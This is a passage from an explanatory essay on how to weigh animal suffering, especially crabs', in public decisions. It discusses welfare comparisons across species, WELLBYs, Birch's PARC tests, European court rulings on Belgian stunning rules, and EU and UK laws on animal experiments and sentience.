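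Browning sets aside the possibility that an animal hates what it appears to enjoy, because an animal that approached what it feared and avoided what it loved would be unlikely to survive. Researchers are more likely to misread a particular sign. Mice urinate in a new place to mark it with their scent, whereas rats do so out of fear. After tethering, levels of corticosteroids, a group of hormones that scientists use to study stress, go down in bulls and up in pigs. Researchers therefore have to learn the signs for each species, and they have had much less opportunity to do this for crabs than for farmed mammals.

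Self-report has similar weaknesses. People differ in how much pain they tolerate and how much they show, and nobody can check whether two people who rate their lives at 7 feel equally well. Consumption, which some economists use as a proxy for well-being, is a rougher measure still. Budolfson and Spears note that these economists often assign everyone in a population the average level of consumption, although they know that consumption is unequal. Crabs can't answer a questionnaire, which rules out survey-based WELLBYs for them and makes any other unit less precise. But governments make decisions about people with measures like these, so the lack of a questionnaire is a poor reason to leave animals out.

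### Converting one animal's experience into another's

Measuring how well each of two animals is doing by its own standards doesn't show how they compare. Browning used to work with two otters, Paddy and Sneezy, and asks readers to imagine measuring their reactions to yabbies, a kind of Australian crayfish. Paddy's combined responses score 200 and Sneezy's score 100. We can't tell from the scores whether Paddy is enjoying her yabbies twice as much or is just more demonstrative. Nobody has a formula for converting Sneezy's scale into Paddy's, as there is for converting inches into centimetres.

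Researchers can get further by assuming the otters are alike in some respect. Suppose that, across all conditions, Paddy's scores run from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180.

- **Similar capacity:** If their best and worst experiences are equally intense, each otter is about 55% of the way up its own scale, so they enjoy the yabbies equally.
- **Similar response:** If a given score reflects the same intensity of feeling in both, Paddy enjoys the yabbies twice as much.

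Evidence can favour one assumption over the other. Similar brains and a shared evolutionary history support the assumption of similar capacity. If several signs that arise through independent mechanisms were all stronger in Paddy, that would support a real difference in feeling. Both kinds of evidence are most useful for comparing members of the same species. Browning also imagines a zoo manager who can afford either a heated rock for one lion or new logs for ten lungfish. She thinks nobody can meaningfully compare the two at present, because lions and lungfish differ so much in their biology and in the signs they give.

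Humans and crabs are more distantly related than lions and lungfish, which are both vertebrates. Neuron counts don't solve the problem of comparing intensity across species, because using them assumes that intensity depends on neurons in the same way in every species. Browning classes this as another form of the similar-response assumption, which needs strong evidence if applied widely. Birch asks whether one dog WELLBY is worth one human WELLBY or seven. He thinks that many conversion rules are possible and that there is too little reason to favour any of them.

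This objection comes closer than the other three to showing that a cross-species sum is impossible. Whether it succeeds depends on why the conversion rule is missing. Browning treats the intensity of an animal's feelings as a fact that we can't determine from the available data, and she expects research on the biology of sentience to help. On that view, a correct conversion exists and the sum is only imprecise, though estimates for chickens differ by a factor of 100,000. If there were no fact about whether a crab's worst pain is milder than a human's, no research could supply the conversion. Birch's claim about insufficient reasons doesn't rule out such a fact.

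Browning adds that a comparison only has to be good enough for its purpose. Either purchase will improve some animal's life, even if the zoo manager picks the one that does less good. This is less reassuring when the question is whether a benefit to crabs justifies a loss to people, because a mistake about the crabs could mean the people lost out for nothing.

Analysts could also settle the conversion by agreement, for instance by counting each individual's welfare equally, whatever its intensity. Browning considers this a possible fallback when direct comparison fails, but warns that such weights risk being arbitrary. For a utilitarian who thinks that equal experiences count equally, they could give entirely the wrong results. Analysts could calculate a total this way, but it would reflect a moral decision. Dung (2023), in *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, develops a research programme that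 breaks wellbeing into several dimensions and suggests ways to test for them. That would preserve more of the evidence, but a cost-benefit sum needs one number, so someone would still have to decide how much each dimension matters.

### Weighing suffering against other values

Even with perfect measurements, two people could agree that banning an experiment would prevent 10,000 hours of severe pain and delay a new treatment by a year, and still disagree about whether to ban it. Birch calls this a value conflict. He prefers that term to "value incommensurability" because he thinks such conflicts can be resolved in many ways, each with a different weighting of the values. He argues that an expert who picks one is imposing it on everybody else.

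Thoma (2021), in *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Public Policy*, cites evidence that many people are reluctant to trade an especially large burden against any number of small ones. Someone with this outlook might hold that no number of slightly cheaper meals could outweigh an animal's hours of agony. A cost-benefit sum can't represent this view, because it adds the savings together, and enough meals would then outweigh the agony. Giving the agony a larger finite weight only increases the number of meals required. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has defended the view as reasonable.

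The objection from values therefore shows that no single sum can fairly represent every reasonable outlook. People who are willing to trade these things off can still each do their own sum, but the sums will differ, which is a difficulty for a government that has to act on behalf of everyone.

### The school-closure advice of 2020

Birch's main example of experts imposing their values comes from Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown, in March 2020, when the government closed schools. Its epidemiological advisers had urged this, calling a strategy that included closures "the only viable strategy at the current time". They wanted to keep hospitals from running out of intensive care beds, which would have been especially dangerous for clinically vulnerable people.

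Closing schools seriously harmed children, who were at very low risk from the disease, and Birch thinks the effects will last far into the future. By recommending closure, the advisers implicitly judged that the expected harm to children mattered less than the expected harm from a high rate of infection. An epidemiologist can estimate how many hospital beds a closure will keep free, but has no special expertise in judging how much disruption to children's lives that would justify.

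Birch calls this the tyranny of expert values, in which the values of expert advisers determine a policy without proper democratic scrutiny. He objects that a small group had to use its own values to make a trade-off for the whole of society. He does not claim that the advisers' weighting was wrong, and he says nobody should envy their position. There was little time for public debate that month, but advisers in such a position can at least set out how closure would harm children and leave the weighing to ministers.

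The episode is weaker evidence against cost-benefit sums than it may seem, because a full sum would have needed an explicit figure for the harm to children. Thoma reports that Paul Dolan, who studies happiness and public policy, thought the UK had concentrated too much on lives lost in the short term and proposed counting all the effects of a policy in WELLBYs. Dolan and Birch both object to advice that leaves out or hides important losses, but Dolan proposes a more complete sum, while Birch proposes a public judgement.

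Birch doesn't think that adding moral philosophers to the advisers would help. Ethicists know the main traditions of moral thought, so they can explain a value conflict and suggest consistent ways to resolve it, but he denies that they have special insight into the correct weightings. Someone who believes that moral expertise exists could reject this. Birch's second reason is that even an ethicist who found the right answer could not make it democratically legitimate, which does not depend on whether moral expertise exists.

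### Whether a common currency avoids the problem

Birch argues that an agreed formula would already contain values, even if experts needed only good data and correct arithmetic to apply it and did not seem to rely on their personal values. Under the WELLBY approach, a proportionate precaution would be whichever one produced the most expected WELLBYs. In his view, this treats good and bad experiences as all that matters in public policy, a utilitarian assumption that many people reasonably reject.

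Supporters of the WELLBY see it as more democratic than that. As the Bennett School (2022) summarises their case, people who rate their life satisfaction take into account everything that matters to them, including health, income and leisure. Every respondent counts equally, and no outsider tells them how to rate their lives. Paul Frijters of the London School of Economics, in a reply to the World Wellbeing Panel, calls the WELLBY the only tool bureaucracies currently have for including well-being in cost-benefit analysis. He also argues that it gives the environment and social concerns much more weight than traditional analysis does.

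This is a fair answer to part of Birch's criticism. A person can be satisfied with a difficult life that contains little pleasure, so measuring life satisfaction doesn't require assuming that only pleasure and pain matter. Birch's description fits Dolan's version better, because Dolan wants to measure the quality of people's experiences. But the democratic features don't apply to animals. A crab can't rate its life, so an outsider has to do it. Giving each respondent equal weight also doesn't determine how much a crab should count.

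Responding to Dolan's version, the philosopher Thoma agrees that policy evaluation should cover all the important effects, including long-term ones, but denies that this requires a single metric. Dolan tries to make his sum fair through equity weights, which count a gain for more when it goes to someone badly off. Thoma points out that such weights can only reflect how the chosen metric is distributed, so weights applied to WELLBYs do not directly reflect inequality in income, opportunities or social standing. People may also value freedom or the natural world apart from any effect on well-being.

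One of her examples concerns risk. A government must choose between two policies for a population of 10 million:

- The first gives everyone an extra 0.002% risk of losing 30 WELLBYs. About 200 people will suffer the loss, for a total of 6,000 WELLBYs.
- The second gives 1,000 people an extra 10% risk of the same loss. About 100 people will suffer it, for a total of 3,000 WELLBYs.

A simple sum favours the second policy because its expected loss is half as large. Thoma thinks there is an intuitive case for the first, which spreads the risk instead of concentrating it on a few people. An analyst can make the sum favour the first policy by applying equity weights to each person's expected loss before anyone knows who will be unlucky. But the sum then depends on the distribution of risk as well as well-being, and calling it a single metric hides this. The same issue could arise with the cost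 of stunning crabs, which might mean slightly higher prices for every customer or a high risk of redundancy for a few workers.

Thoma also argues that to produce one number, a social scientist has to take a position on what well-being is, whose well-being counts and how to treat unequal risks. A recommendation based on that number can then look like a scientific result, which makes it hard for ministers to depart from it. Thoma sees this as a threat to democracy, in which elected officials should resolve value conflicts in a way the public can scrutinise.

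Thoma considers two remedies. Researchers could involve the public and elected officials in every contested value judgement behind the metric, but this would be a large undertaking, and she doubts that the result would look much like Dolan's sum. They could instead present the sum as one reasonable evaluation among several and be open about its assumptions. She prefers this because comparing several metrics might reveal an option that looks good from most moral perspectives. She accepts that decision-makers will still have to make trade-offs, and her proposal gives them better information but no rule for choosing when the metrics disagree.

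### Replies in defence of the sum

Defenders can respond that people who refuse to calculate still weigh suffering implicitly, and that a published figure at least gives critics something to dispute. In the crab example, stunning costs £12 for every hour of boiling it averts. A processor who refuses to pay acts as if averting an hour of boiling, discounted for the chance that crabs feel nothing, were worth less than £12. Faria's (2024) review of Tatjana Višak's book *Capacity for Welfare Across Species* makes a similar point about society as a whole. People kill billions of animals for food every year and neglect countless others in floods and fires, and Faria thinks these decisions reflect an assumed hierarchy of welfare. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* argues that people who want to spend limited resources as effectively as possible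 have to compare species.

The £12 figure, however, describes what the processor did and may have nothing to do with its reasons. Perhaps the firm had no money, or nobody there had thought about crabs. An implied weighting may also be bad. Budolfson and Spears discuss work by Kevin Wong, who estimated how some decisions in effective altruism implicitly value animal well-being against human well-being. Wong did not think these valuations were a plausible guide to the right trade-off.

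Birch can accept most of this reply, since he objects to hidden weightings. Making the sum explicit lets others scrutinize its weighting but does not give them a reason to adopt it. If the epidemiologists had published a figure for the harm to children, parents would have known what to argue about, but the epidemiologists would still have chosen the figure.

A better argument for the sum is that unaided judgement has predictable faults. Few people feel ten times as concerned on hearing that a factory boils ten million crabs instead of one million, although ten times as much suffering may be at stake. People are also poor judges of unfamiliar animals. Browning thinks humans probably cannot imagine being another animal well enough to compare welfare across species. Someone comparing the welfare of a lion and a lungfish would mostly be reporting their own preferences and biases. Policy analysts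 can overlook animals entirely when they have no numbers for them. Budolfson and Spears say this is partly due to prejudice, but that the lack of good methods for quantifying animal well-being is increasingly to blame.

These are strong reasons to have a sum available, because multiplication corrects the neglect of numbers and discussion alone may not. The sum helps less against bias towards familiar animals, because Rethink Priorities' method lowers the scores of little-studied species. A bias in what scientists choose to study can therefore affect the total as well as people's intuitions.

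Defenders also point out that a citizens' panel must trade off values too. Birch agrees, and says its members will use their own values. He claims only that a well-constructed panel's values will represent those of society as a whole, so its verdict will be close to what everyone would have decided with the same information and time to deliberate. This answers the objection about authority if the panel is representative. But doubts about probabilities, measurement and conversion between species apply to the panel's judgement as much as to an analyst's calculation, so Birch's case for preferring the panel rests almost entirely on the conflict of values.

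Even the division between factual questions for experts and value questions for the public is hard to maintain. In *Sentience and society*, Wandrey and Halina argue that Birch's framework doesn't sufficiently account for the values already present in science. One example is the somewhat arbitrary exponent in Duffy's estimates of the probability of sentience. If the evidence doesn't determine the exponent, someone has to choose it, and a person who fears overlooking suffering may choose differently from one who fears wasting money. Analysts have even more freedom when they choose how to convert suffering between species. When experts report one figure from a wide range without explaining why they chose it, they can settle a value question that was meant for the public.

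### How Birch would use a sum

Birch writes that there is very often, and perhaps always, no appropriate way to weigh expected harms and benefits in a common currency. His argument supports only the narrower conclusion that no particular weighting has the authority to settle a public decision, though his wording could suggest that the sum is impossible. His practical proposal matches the narrower conclusion. He says that cost-benefit and harm-benefit analyses "do have a place in a good procedure". Experts can present the results in an accessible form to a panel considering whether a precaution does enough and whether it imposes unnecessary burdens. He rejects letting the value judgements and subjective probabilities in an analysis dictate the policy without deliberation and scrutiny.

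In the crab case, the analyst could report the cost per crab and the break-even value at several prices for an hour of suffering. Reporting only that the benefits of stunning are 1.9 times its costs would hide the choice of £1,000 an hour and of one welfare range among many. A panel that voted against stunning could then explain whether it doubted that crabs suffer, put a lower price on their suffering or gave more weight to something outside the sum, such as jobs in the industry.

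## How law weighs suffering without a common unit

Judges and licensing authorities in Europe regularly decide how much people must give up to spare an animal pain, much as a panel would if it were deciding whether to make a processor stun crabs. They work through a fixed series of questions, sort suffering into broad classes and give reasons for the result, without converting the pain into money or well-being years. Most of their cases concern vertebrates, which lawmakers already accept as sentient, so the disputes are about how much the animals suffer and how much people should give up to prevent it.

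### The proportionality test

When a government restricts people's freedom in pursuit of some other goal, European courts ask whether the restriction is proportionate. In its standard form the test has four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim:** the government must be pursuing a goal that the law recognises as a reason for restricting the freedom.
2. **Suitability:** the measure must be capable of advancing that goal.
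3. **Necessity:** no less restrictive measure would achieve the goal equally well.
4. **Balance:** the burden must not be out of proportion to the benefit.

Suppose a government ordered the crab processor from the earlier example to buy the £600,000 machine that averts 90% of the suffering. The order would fail at the third step, necessity, because the full stunner averts all of it for £500,000. An order to buy the full stunner is harder to judge, because a £200,000 machine averts 80% of the suffering. If the government's aim is to end the suffering, the cheaper machine doesn't achieve it, so the order passes the third step and the government has to justify the extra £300,000 at the fourth. If the aim is only to reduce the suffering substantially, the cheaper machine is enough and the order fails. The way a government states its aim can therefore decide the case before the weighing at the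 fourth step.

The same feature appears in EU policy on uncertain risks. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) concerns dangers to the environment and to human, animal or plant health. It sets these conditions for measures that governments take before the science is settled:

- They are proportionate to the chosen level of protection.
- They treat comparable situations alike.
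- They are consistent with similar measures already taken.
- They rest on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.
- Governments review them as new scientific data appear.
- They can assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The European Commission (2000) presented these conditions partly as a guard against protectionism disguised as caution. The fourth is broader than a cost-benefit sum. The Commission wants an economic analysis where one is appropriate and feasible, but says the examination must also cover matters such as whether the public would accept each option. It also treats the acceptable level of risk as a political decision. This is close to Birch's view that a sum can inform a decision without determining it.

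The last condition is awkward to apply to sentience. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but under the precautionary principle an authority may require the producer to prove that it is safe. The authority must decide this case by case. A seafood company could never prove that crabs feel nothing, but an authority could reasonably require it to show how quickly its slaughter method makes a crab unresponsive.

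### The Belgian stunning rules

The most thoroughly argued European cases on animal suffering concern religious slaughter. A 2009 EU regulation requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them. It exempts religious rites but lets member states adopt stricter rules. The Belgian region of Flanders removed the exemption in January 2019, and Wallonia did so that September. Under the new rules, stunning for a religious rite must be reversible and must not kill the animal. In practice this means electronarcosis, an electric shock from which a sheep would soon wake if its throat were not cut. The sheep therefore dies from loss of blood rather than from the shock. Anyone who breaks the Flemish rule can face up to five years in prison.

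Jewish law and some interpretations of Islamic law forbid any form of stunning before slaughter. Jewish and Muslim groups challenged the rules requiring stunning as a violation of their freedom to manifest their religion, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights both protect. Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the Flemish case to the EU's highest court.

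That court upheld the rules, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-336/19 Centraal Israëlitisch Consistorie van België and Others* (2020) records. It accepted that the decree restricted religious freedom, but found that the decree left the essence of the right intact because it governed only one aspect of the rite. It then applied the test:

- **Aim:** Animal welfare is an objective of general interest in the EU, whose treaty describes animals as sentient beings.
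- **Suitability:** Reversible stunning is an appropriate way to promote their welfare.
- **Necessity:** The European Food Safety Authority had reported a scientific consensus that prior stunning is the best way to reduce an animal's suffering at the time of killing.
- **Balance:** The Flemish parliament had relied on research showing that stunning does not impair bleeding. Modern societies attach increasing importance to animal welfare, and believers could still import meat from unstunned animals.

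The judges concluded that the decree struck "a fair balance". In their reasoning on proportionality, they did not say how many animals or believers were affected, how many seconds of pain stunning would prevent, or what gain in welfare would have been too small to justify the restriction.

Their reasoning is weakest on necessity. Evidence that stunning is the best method for the animal doesn't by itself show that a milder rule would be inadequate. The Flemish government answered that milder measures might reduce the harm somewhat but would leave severe suffering in place. Since its stated aim was to eliminate all avoidable suffering, no milder measure could achieve it.

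But Flanders did not pursue that aim fully. Electronarcosis was not yet practical for cattle, which slaughterhouses normally stun with a device that damages the brain. Both rites require the animal to be in good condition when its throat is cut, so the decree lets slaughterers use the device on cattle immediately after the cut. Flanders therefore allowed cattle some avoidable suffering out of respect for religion. The parliament had already balanced the two values when it wrote the decree, and the claim that no milder measure would be enough partly reflects that balance.

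Advocate General Hogan, the court's adviser, had reached the opposite conclusion. As Hehemann (2021) explains in *Religious Slaughtering, a Stunning Matter*, Hogan thought that member states could add conditions to religious slaughter, such as requiring a vet to be present, but could not effectively abolish an exemption that the EU's legislators had granted. Hehemann thinks the court read the regulation correctly, because the measures the regulation permits must still be proportionate.

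### The second ruling, in Strasbourg

After the Constitutional Court dismissed their case, the groups turned to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against them unanimously in *Case of Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024). Verniers (2024), in *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium*, calls the decision a landmark with implications for animal welfare beyond Belgium.

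The Strasbourg judges had more difficulty with the first step than their EU counterparts. The Convention allows states to restrict religious practice only for listed purposes, such as public safety, health and morals, and animal welfare is not on the list. The court decided for the first time that states could restrict it to protect animal welfare, as part of "public morals". It pointed out that ideas of morality change, and that in 2009 it had accepted the same aim as a reason for Britain's ban on fox hunting.

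The court weighed the believers' freedom against a moral concern that many Belgians share. It said that these were not two rights of equal value, because the Convention does not protect animals as such. An animal's protection therefore depends on how much people care about it, as it does in Bennett and colleagues' survey of food shoppers.

The judges allowed Belgium a margin of appreciation, a range of choices with which an international court will not interfere, in deciding whether the restriction was "necessary in a democratic society". They said the margin could not be narrow, because European states disagree about religious slaughter and are gradually moving towards more protection for animals. They then looked mainly at how Belgium had made the decision. The Flemish parliament had held hearings with religious, veterinary and animal welfare bodies, and an independent intermediary had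 consulted them again before proposing reversible stunning. Flanders adopted its decree by 88 votes to none with one abstention, and Wallonia by 66 to none with three abstentions. Two courts had already examined the religious objections in detail.

The judges found no serious evidence against the parliaments' conclusion that a less radical measure would not be enough. They declined to decide whether reversible stunning satisfied Jewish or Islamic law, but counted the option as a sign that the parliaments had looked for a compromise. They noted that the applicants had not shown that suitable meat had become harder to get.

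### What the critics dispute

Granet and van Calster (2024), in *The Unkindest Cut of All*, accuse the court of deferring to Belgium on whether milder measures were available, without testing the evidence. This is a serious criticism because a careful procedure can still produce an unfair result. Such a procedure offers less protection to small religious minorities, who can be heard at every stage and still be outvoted. A vote of 88 to none is little evidence of whether their interests received enough weight.

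Belgium's own institutions also disagreed. The Conseil d'État, which advises Belgian parliaments on draft laws, found in 2006 and again in 2017 that ending the exemption would restrict religious freedom disproportionately. The Brussels region rejected a similar ban in 2022. These bodies had much the same science as Flanders and Wallonia and argued through the same four steps, but reached a different conclusion.

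The judges disagreed about the third step. According to the judgment, a measure is proportionate only if nothing less intrusive would achieve the aim. Judge Koskelo, joined by Judge Kūris, accepted the outcome but objected that in earlier cases about general laws the court had asked only whether the legislature had stayed within its margin. Judge Yüksel agreed with her and wanted the court to concentrate on the balance between the competing interests. The judgment's stricter reading favours the people a precaution burdens, since they can defeat the measure by pointing to a milder one that works as well. Under Koskelo's reading, a parliament may sometimes choose the more demanding rule even when such an alternative exists. Birch must choose between the same two readings when he defines reasonable necessity, one of his PARC tests.

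Both European courts relied on the possibility of importing meat, and critics attack this part of their reasoning most effectively. Hehemann notes that the Court of Justice itself listed nine member states that require stunning before or just after the cut, and that Poland, a major exporter of kosher and halal meat, had proposed restricting its exports. A ban might be proportionate while few countries have one but no longer be proportionate once most do. Granet and van Calster call this a potential sunset clause in the ruling. They add that access to meat doesn't replace access to the rite, just as Catholics would lose something if they could import consecrated hosts but not consecrate any at home.

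Imports also weaken the animal welfare case for the ban. If believers buy meat from animals slaughtered without stunning elsewhere, the ban has moved some of the suffering abroad without preventing it. Belgium's Constitutional Court took the more consistent position that foreign laws have no bearing on whether the decree is proportionate. It added that a region that cannot stop imports may still prevent the suffering within its power.

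The applicants also complained that hunters and anglers may kill animals without stunning them. The European Court of Human Rights replied that the situations are not comparable because hunters kill wild animals in very different conditions from those in a slaughterhouse. Its reasons don't explain why a pastime should receive an exemption that a religious duty does not, though Granet and van Calster are too harsh in saying that it gave none. If the aim is to spare animals avoidable pain, the fact that nobody can stun a deer before shooting it is as much a reason to restrict hunting as to exempt it.

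### Harm and benefit in animal experiments

In religious slaughter, a rule that benefits animals burdens people, whereas in research the authorities ask whether the expected knowledge justifies the burden on animals. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) covers experiments on live vertebrates and on cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. It applies to any procedure likely to cause at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as the skilled insertion of a needle.

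Researchers have to apply to a public authority before starting a project. The authority checks that the project has a scientific, educational or legal justification and that its purpose justifies using animals. It also checks that the researchers have applied the Three Rs: replacing animals with other methods where they can, using as few as possible, and refining the procedures to reduce suffering. After these checks, it carries out the harm-benefit analysis. This order resembles the proportionality test. The Three Rs correspond to the necessity step, because they remove any harm that the scientists could avoid while still answering their question, and the harm-benefit analysis corresponds to the final balancing step.

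To describe the harm, researchers propose a severity class for each procedure, and the authority assesses the proposal and assigns the class. The Directive has four:

| Class | What the animal is likely to experience | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | General anaesthesia throughout, from which it never wakes | Surgery that ends in death under anaesthesia |
| Mild | Short-term mild pain, suffering or distress | Taking a small sample from the ear |
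| Moderate | Short-term moderate pain, or long-lasting mild pain | Abdominal surgery with suitable pain relief |
| Severe | Severe pain, or long-lasting moderate pain | A toxicity test that continues until the animal dies |

The classes combine intensity with duration. Long-lasting mild pain is in the same class as short-term moderate pain, so lawmakers made a rough trade-off between intensity and duration. They made it once, in public, and did not have to specify how many hours of mild pain equal an hour of moderate pain. The Welfare Footprint researchers leave that trade-off to whoever uses their figures.

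*Assessing harms to animals* explains that EU and UK law both require the severity of an experiment to be classified before it begins. Reviewers also limit how severe each procedure may become, so staff know when they must intervene. Unlike a simple cost-benefit calculation, the Directive has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the expected benefit. Researchers may not cause severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to last and that they cannot relieve, unless a government uses an emergency clause for exceptional cases.

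For procedures below the ceiling, the authority must judge whether the expected outcome justifies the harm, "taking into account ethical considerations". Norecopa's *Harm-Benefit Assessment* explains that the outcome may ultimately benefit people, animals or the environment. The law doesn't specify how much benefit a moderate procedure needs or how likely the benefit must be. The official guidance in *Evaluación y evaluación retrospectiva* (2013) lists factors to consider when assessing benefits, but evaluators must still decide how much each one counts.

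A severity class also describes what an individual animal goes through, regardless of how many animals are used. An experiment that causes moderate pain to ten mice and one that does the same to ten thousand are both classed as "moderate", so reviewers have to consider the number separately.

### Bateson's cube

In 1986 the British ethologist Patrick Bateson proposed a way to make this kind of decision with ordered categories. He drew a cube whose three edges represented the amount of animal suffering, the quality of the research and the certainty of medical benefit. Each proposed experiment has a position in the cube, and those in the region of high suffering, poor research and little prospect of benefit should not go ahead. Good research that causes little suffering can go ahead even if its medical benefit is uncertain. As the suffering increases, the research has to be better and the medical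 benefit more certain.

Bateson's method requires a committee only to rank experiments separately on suffering, scientific quality and certainty of benefit, and to decide which combinations to forbid. Nobody has to add suffering to quality. Suppose a committee uses three levels on each scale, which gives 27 possible combinations, and approves an experiment with moderate suffering, medium quality and a high certainty of benefit. To be consistent, it must also approve the three other combinations that are at least as good on every scale, such as one with the same quality and certainty but only mild suffering. If it rejects an experiment with severe suffering, medium quality and medium certainty, it must also reject the three other combinations that are no better on any scale. Together, the two decisions settle eight of the 27 combinations.

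The other 19 still need a judgement, and people with different values will draw the boundary through them in different places. The cube shows this disagreement but doesn't resolve it. It also has no scale for the size of the benefit, only for its certainty, so a sure but trivial improvement could score higher than a fair chance of curing a common disease. The number of animals has no scale either. A committee could add scales, but each one increases the number of combinations that the rankings don't settle.

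### How consistently committees decide

If committees decide by judgement, it matters whether two of them would reach the same verdict on the same project. The psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog tested this in the United States in 2001. They collected 150 recently reviewed proposals for research on animal behaviour from 50 randomly selected university and college committees. A second committee then reviewed each proposal without knowing the first one's decision. The two committees agreed no more often than chance would predict, whether or not the research involved pain or death for the animals.

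This poor result does not apply directly to Europe, because American committees did not work under the Directive and their task was not built around a harm-benefit analysis. Committees can also disagree because one finds a proposal unclear or wants more information, rather than because they value suffering differently. The study does show that giving informed people a set of rules does not by itself make their verdicts reliable.

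In a smaller Swedish study from 2021, Svea Jörgensen and colleagues analysed 18 applications under the Directive and the committees' decisions on them. Most decisions contained no harm-benefit analysis, although the law required one, and the application forms did not ask for all the information the committees needed to do one. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is across Europe, but it suggests that some inconsistency comes from committees skipping the weighing. Better forms and a duty to record reasons could partly fix this.

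*Solving the riddle by puzzling it out* (2025) describes guidance for reviewers as sparse and combines existing approaches into a compound model with a practical tool. Such a tool can make reviewers consider the same factors in the same order. To find out whether it also brings their verdicts closer together, its designers would need to run something like the American experiment again, with two committees using the tool on the same proposals.

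### The UK's sentience law

While courts and research authorities deal with particular rules and projects, the UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* applies to government policy in general, from farming to transport. It covers all non-human vertebrates, cephalopods, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs, and a minister can extend it to other invertebrates.

The Act created an Animal Sentience Committee, whose members the Secretary of State appoints. The committee may examine any government policy, during its development or afterwards, and report on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to how it might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings. It may also recommend what they should do to meet that standard as the policy develops. The Secretary of State must give Parliament a written response within three months.

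The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* accurately describe this as an accountability mechanism. Ministers do not have to follow the committee's recommendations or choose the policy that is best for animals. A minister who studied a policy's effects on fish and decided that cheaper energy mattered more could still have given those effects "all due regard". The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which advises on ethical questions in science and medicine, observes that "all due regard" implies a judgement about what kind and degree of attention is due. The Act sets no scale for making that judgement.

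In this respect the Act resembles Birch's second principle, which also lets people decide against any precaution once they have considered the matter. The Act is weaker in practice because the committee chooses which policies to examine, and ministers don't have to respond on policies it leaves out. The committee's recommendations must also respect customs relating to religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. It would therefore struggle to recommend the rule Flanders adopted, even if its members thought the scientific case for stunning was overwhelming.

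Jowitt (2022), in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, thought the law could be far-reaching and had received too little attention, though he accepted that its actual impact was still uncertain. Much depends on how Parliament uses ministers' responses. A minister who has to explain in public why a policy will hurt animals may change it, but only if somebody is likely to challenge the explanation.

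## Four tests for judging a precaution

The phrase "all due regard" leaves ministers to decide how much regard is due. Birch tries to give decision-makers more guidance by dividing the question of whether a precaution is proportionate into four smaller ones. He calls them the PARC tests, after permissibility in principle, adequacy, reasonable necessity and consistency. A citizens' panel would apply them in that order to a shortlist of options, setting aside any that failed a test and treating any that passed all four as proportionate.

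Birch calls this a pragmatic analysis. He doubts that ordinary words like "proportionate" have exact definitions, so he proposes a sequence of questions for people to discuss, which should give them confidence in the answer. In each test, experts supply the facts and the panel makes the central value judgement.

| Test | What the response must do | What experts supply | What the panel judges | Illustration |
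|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissibility in principle | Fit shared values well enough to form part of a proportionate response in the right circumstances | Which rights it would suspend, and its other likely harms and costs | Whether a lawful option still departs too far from shared moral values | Compulsory vaccination |
| Adequacy | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, reduce it as much as any permissible option could | How far each option is likely to reduce the risk, how sure they are, and the results of any cost-benefit analysis | What level of risk is acceptable | The everyday risks of driving and meeting people |
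| Reasonable necessity | Impose no harm or cost beyond what is reasonably necessary for adequacy, and minimise the rest | How the adequate options compare in harms and costs | Whether the panel can justify those harms and costs to the people affected | The EU's 2018 ban on three pesticides |
| Consistency | Fit people's attitude to other risks, including any that the response creates | How people have managed comparable risks, and which new risks would arise | Whether to resolve an inconsistency by breaking with past practice or by changing the response | Conflicting pandemic measures |

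### Permissibility in principle

As part of the first test, lawyers tell the panel whether an option is compatible with international human rights law. Birch expects very few options to fail at this stage, because governments may restrict many rights when they have a legitimate aim and the restriction is proportionate. The COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, lawfully suspended several of these "qualified" rights. An option that suspends a qualified right stays on the list even if it might turn out to be disproportionate.

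A few rights set stricter limits. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, protects people from abuses including torture, slavery and medical experiments without their consent. Birch treats any precaution that violates one of these rights as automatically disproportionate. His list includes freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Taken literally, that could make the Belgian stunning rules fail the first test, although two European courts upheld them. To avoid this, a panel would have to distinguish between holding a religious belief and practising it, because the European Convention on Human Rights allows states to restrict religious practice for certain purposes.

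The list also includes the right to life, which Birch finds harder to apply. A government that restricts medical research may foresee that patients will miss out on a cure, but he argues that the restriction doesn't violate anyone's right to life. A very large loss to patients therefore doesn't rule out an option at the first test, and someone has to weigh it later.

The other part of the test is moral. Birch imagines a panel considering compulsory vaccination during a pandemic. Lawyers tell the panel that it could be lawful, since a government can suspend the right to refuse medical treatment when this is a proportionate way to protect public health. The panel might still find the idea deeply unethical and discard it without comparing it with the alternatives.

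An option passes this test if it could be part of an ethical response in the right circumstances. Many people who object to compulsory vaccination for a mild disease would accept it for one that killed a third of those infected, so they should let the option go forward to the later tests. Only people who oppose compulsory vaccination however deadly the disease should reject it here.

### Adequacy

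An adequate response does enough about the risk, but it need not remove the risk or even make it negligible. None of the many measures governments took against COVID-19 made the threat less than urgent. Birch therefore counts a response as adequate if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, when no option can do that, if it reduces the risk as much as any permissible option can.

He declines to set a general limit, such as a 10% chance of harm. Any single number would be arbitrary and would ignore important differences between cases. It would also require agreed, precise probabilities, which people don't have when they disagree about whether a being is sentient.

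Birch argues that deciding what level of risk is acceptable is a value judgement. People tolerate some risk of injury when they drive, and some risk of catching a disease when they share a room with others. Experts can estimate these risks, but in his view the people who will be taking them should decide how much is acceptable.

Drivers accept danger partly for their own benefit and can judge whether it is worth it, whereas the people who decide how to treat an animal impose the danger on it. This makes the question a moral one, and an objector might want to leave it to ethicists. Birch replies, as he does about expert advisers in general, that a democracy should settle such conflicts democratically.

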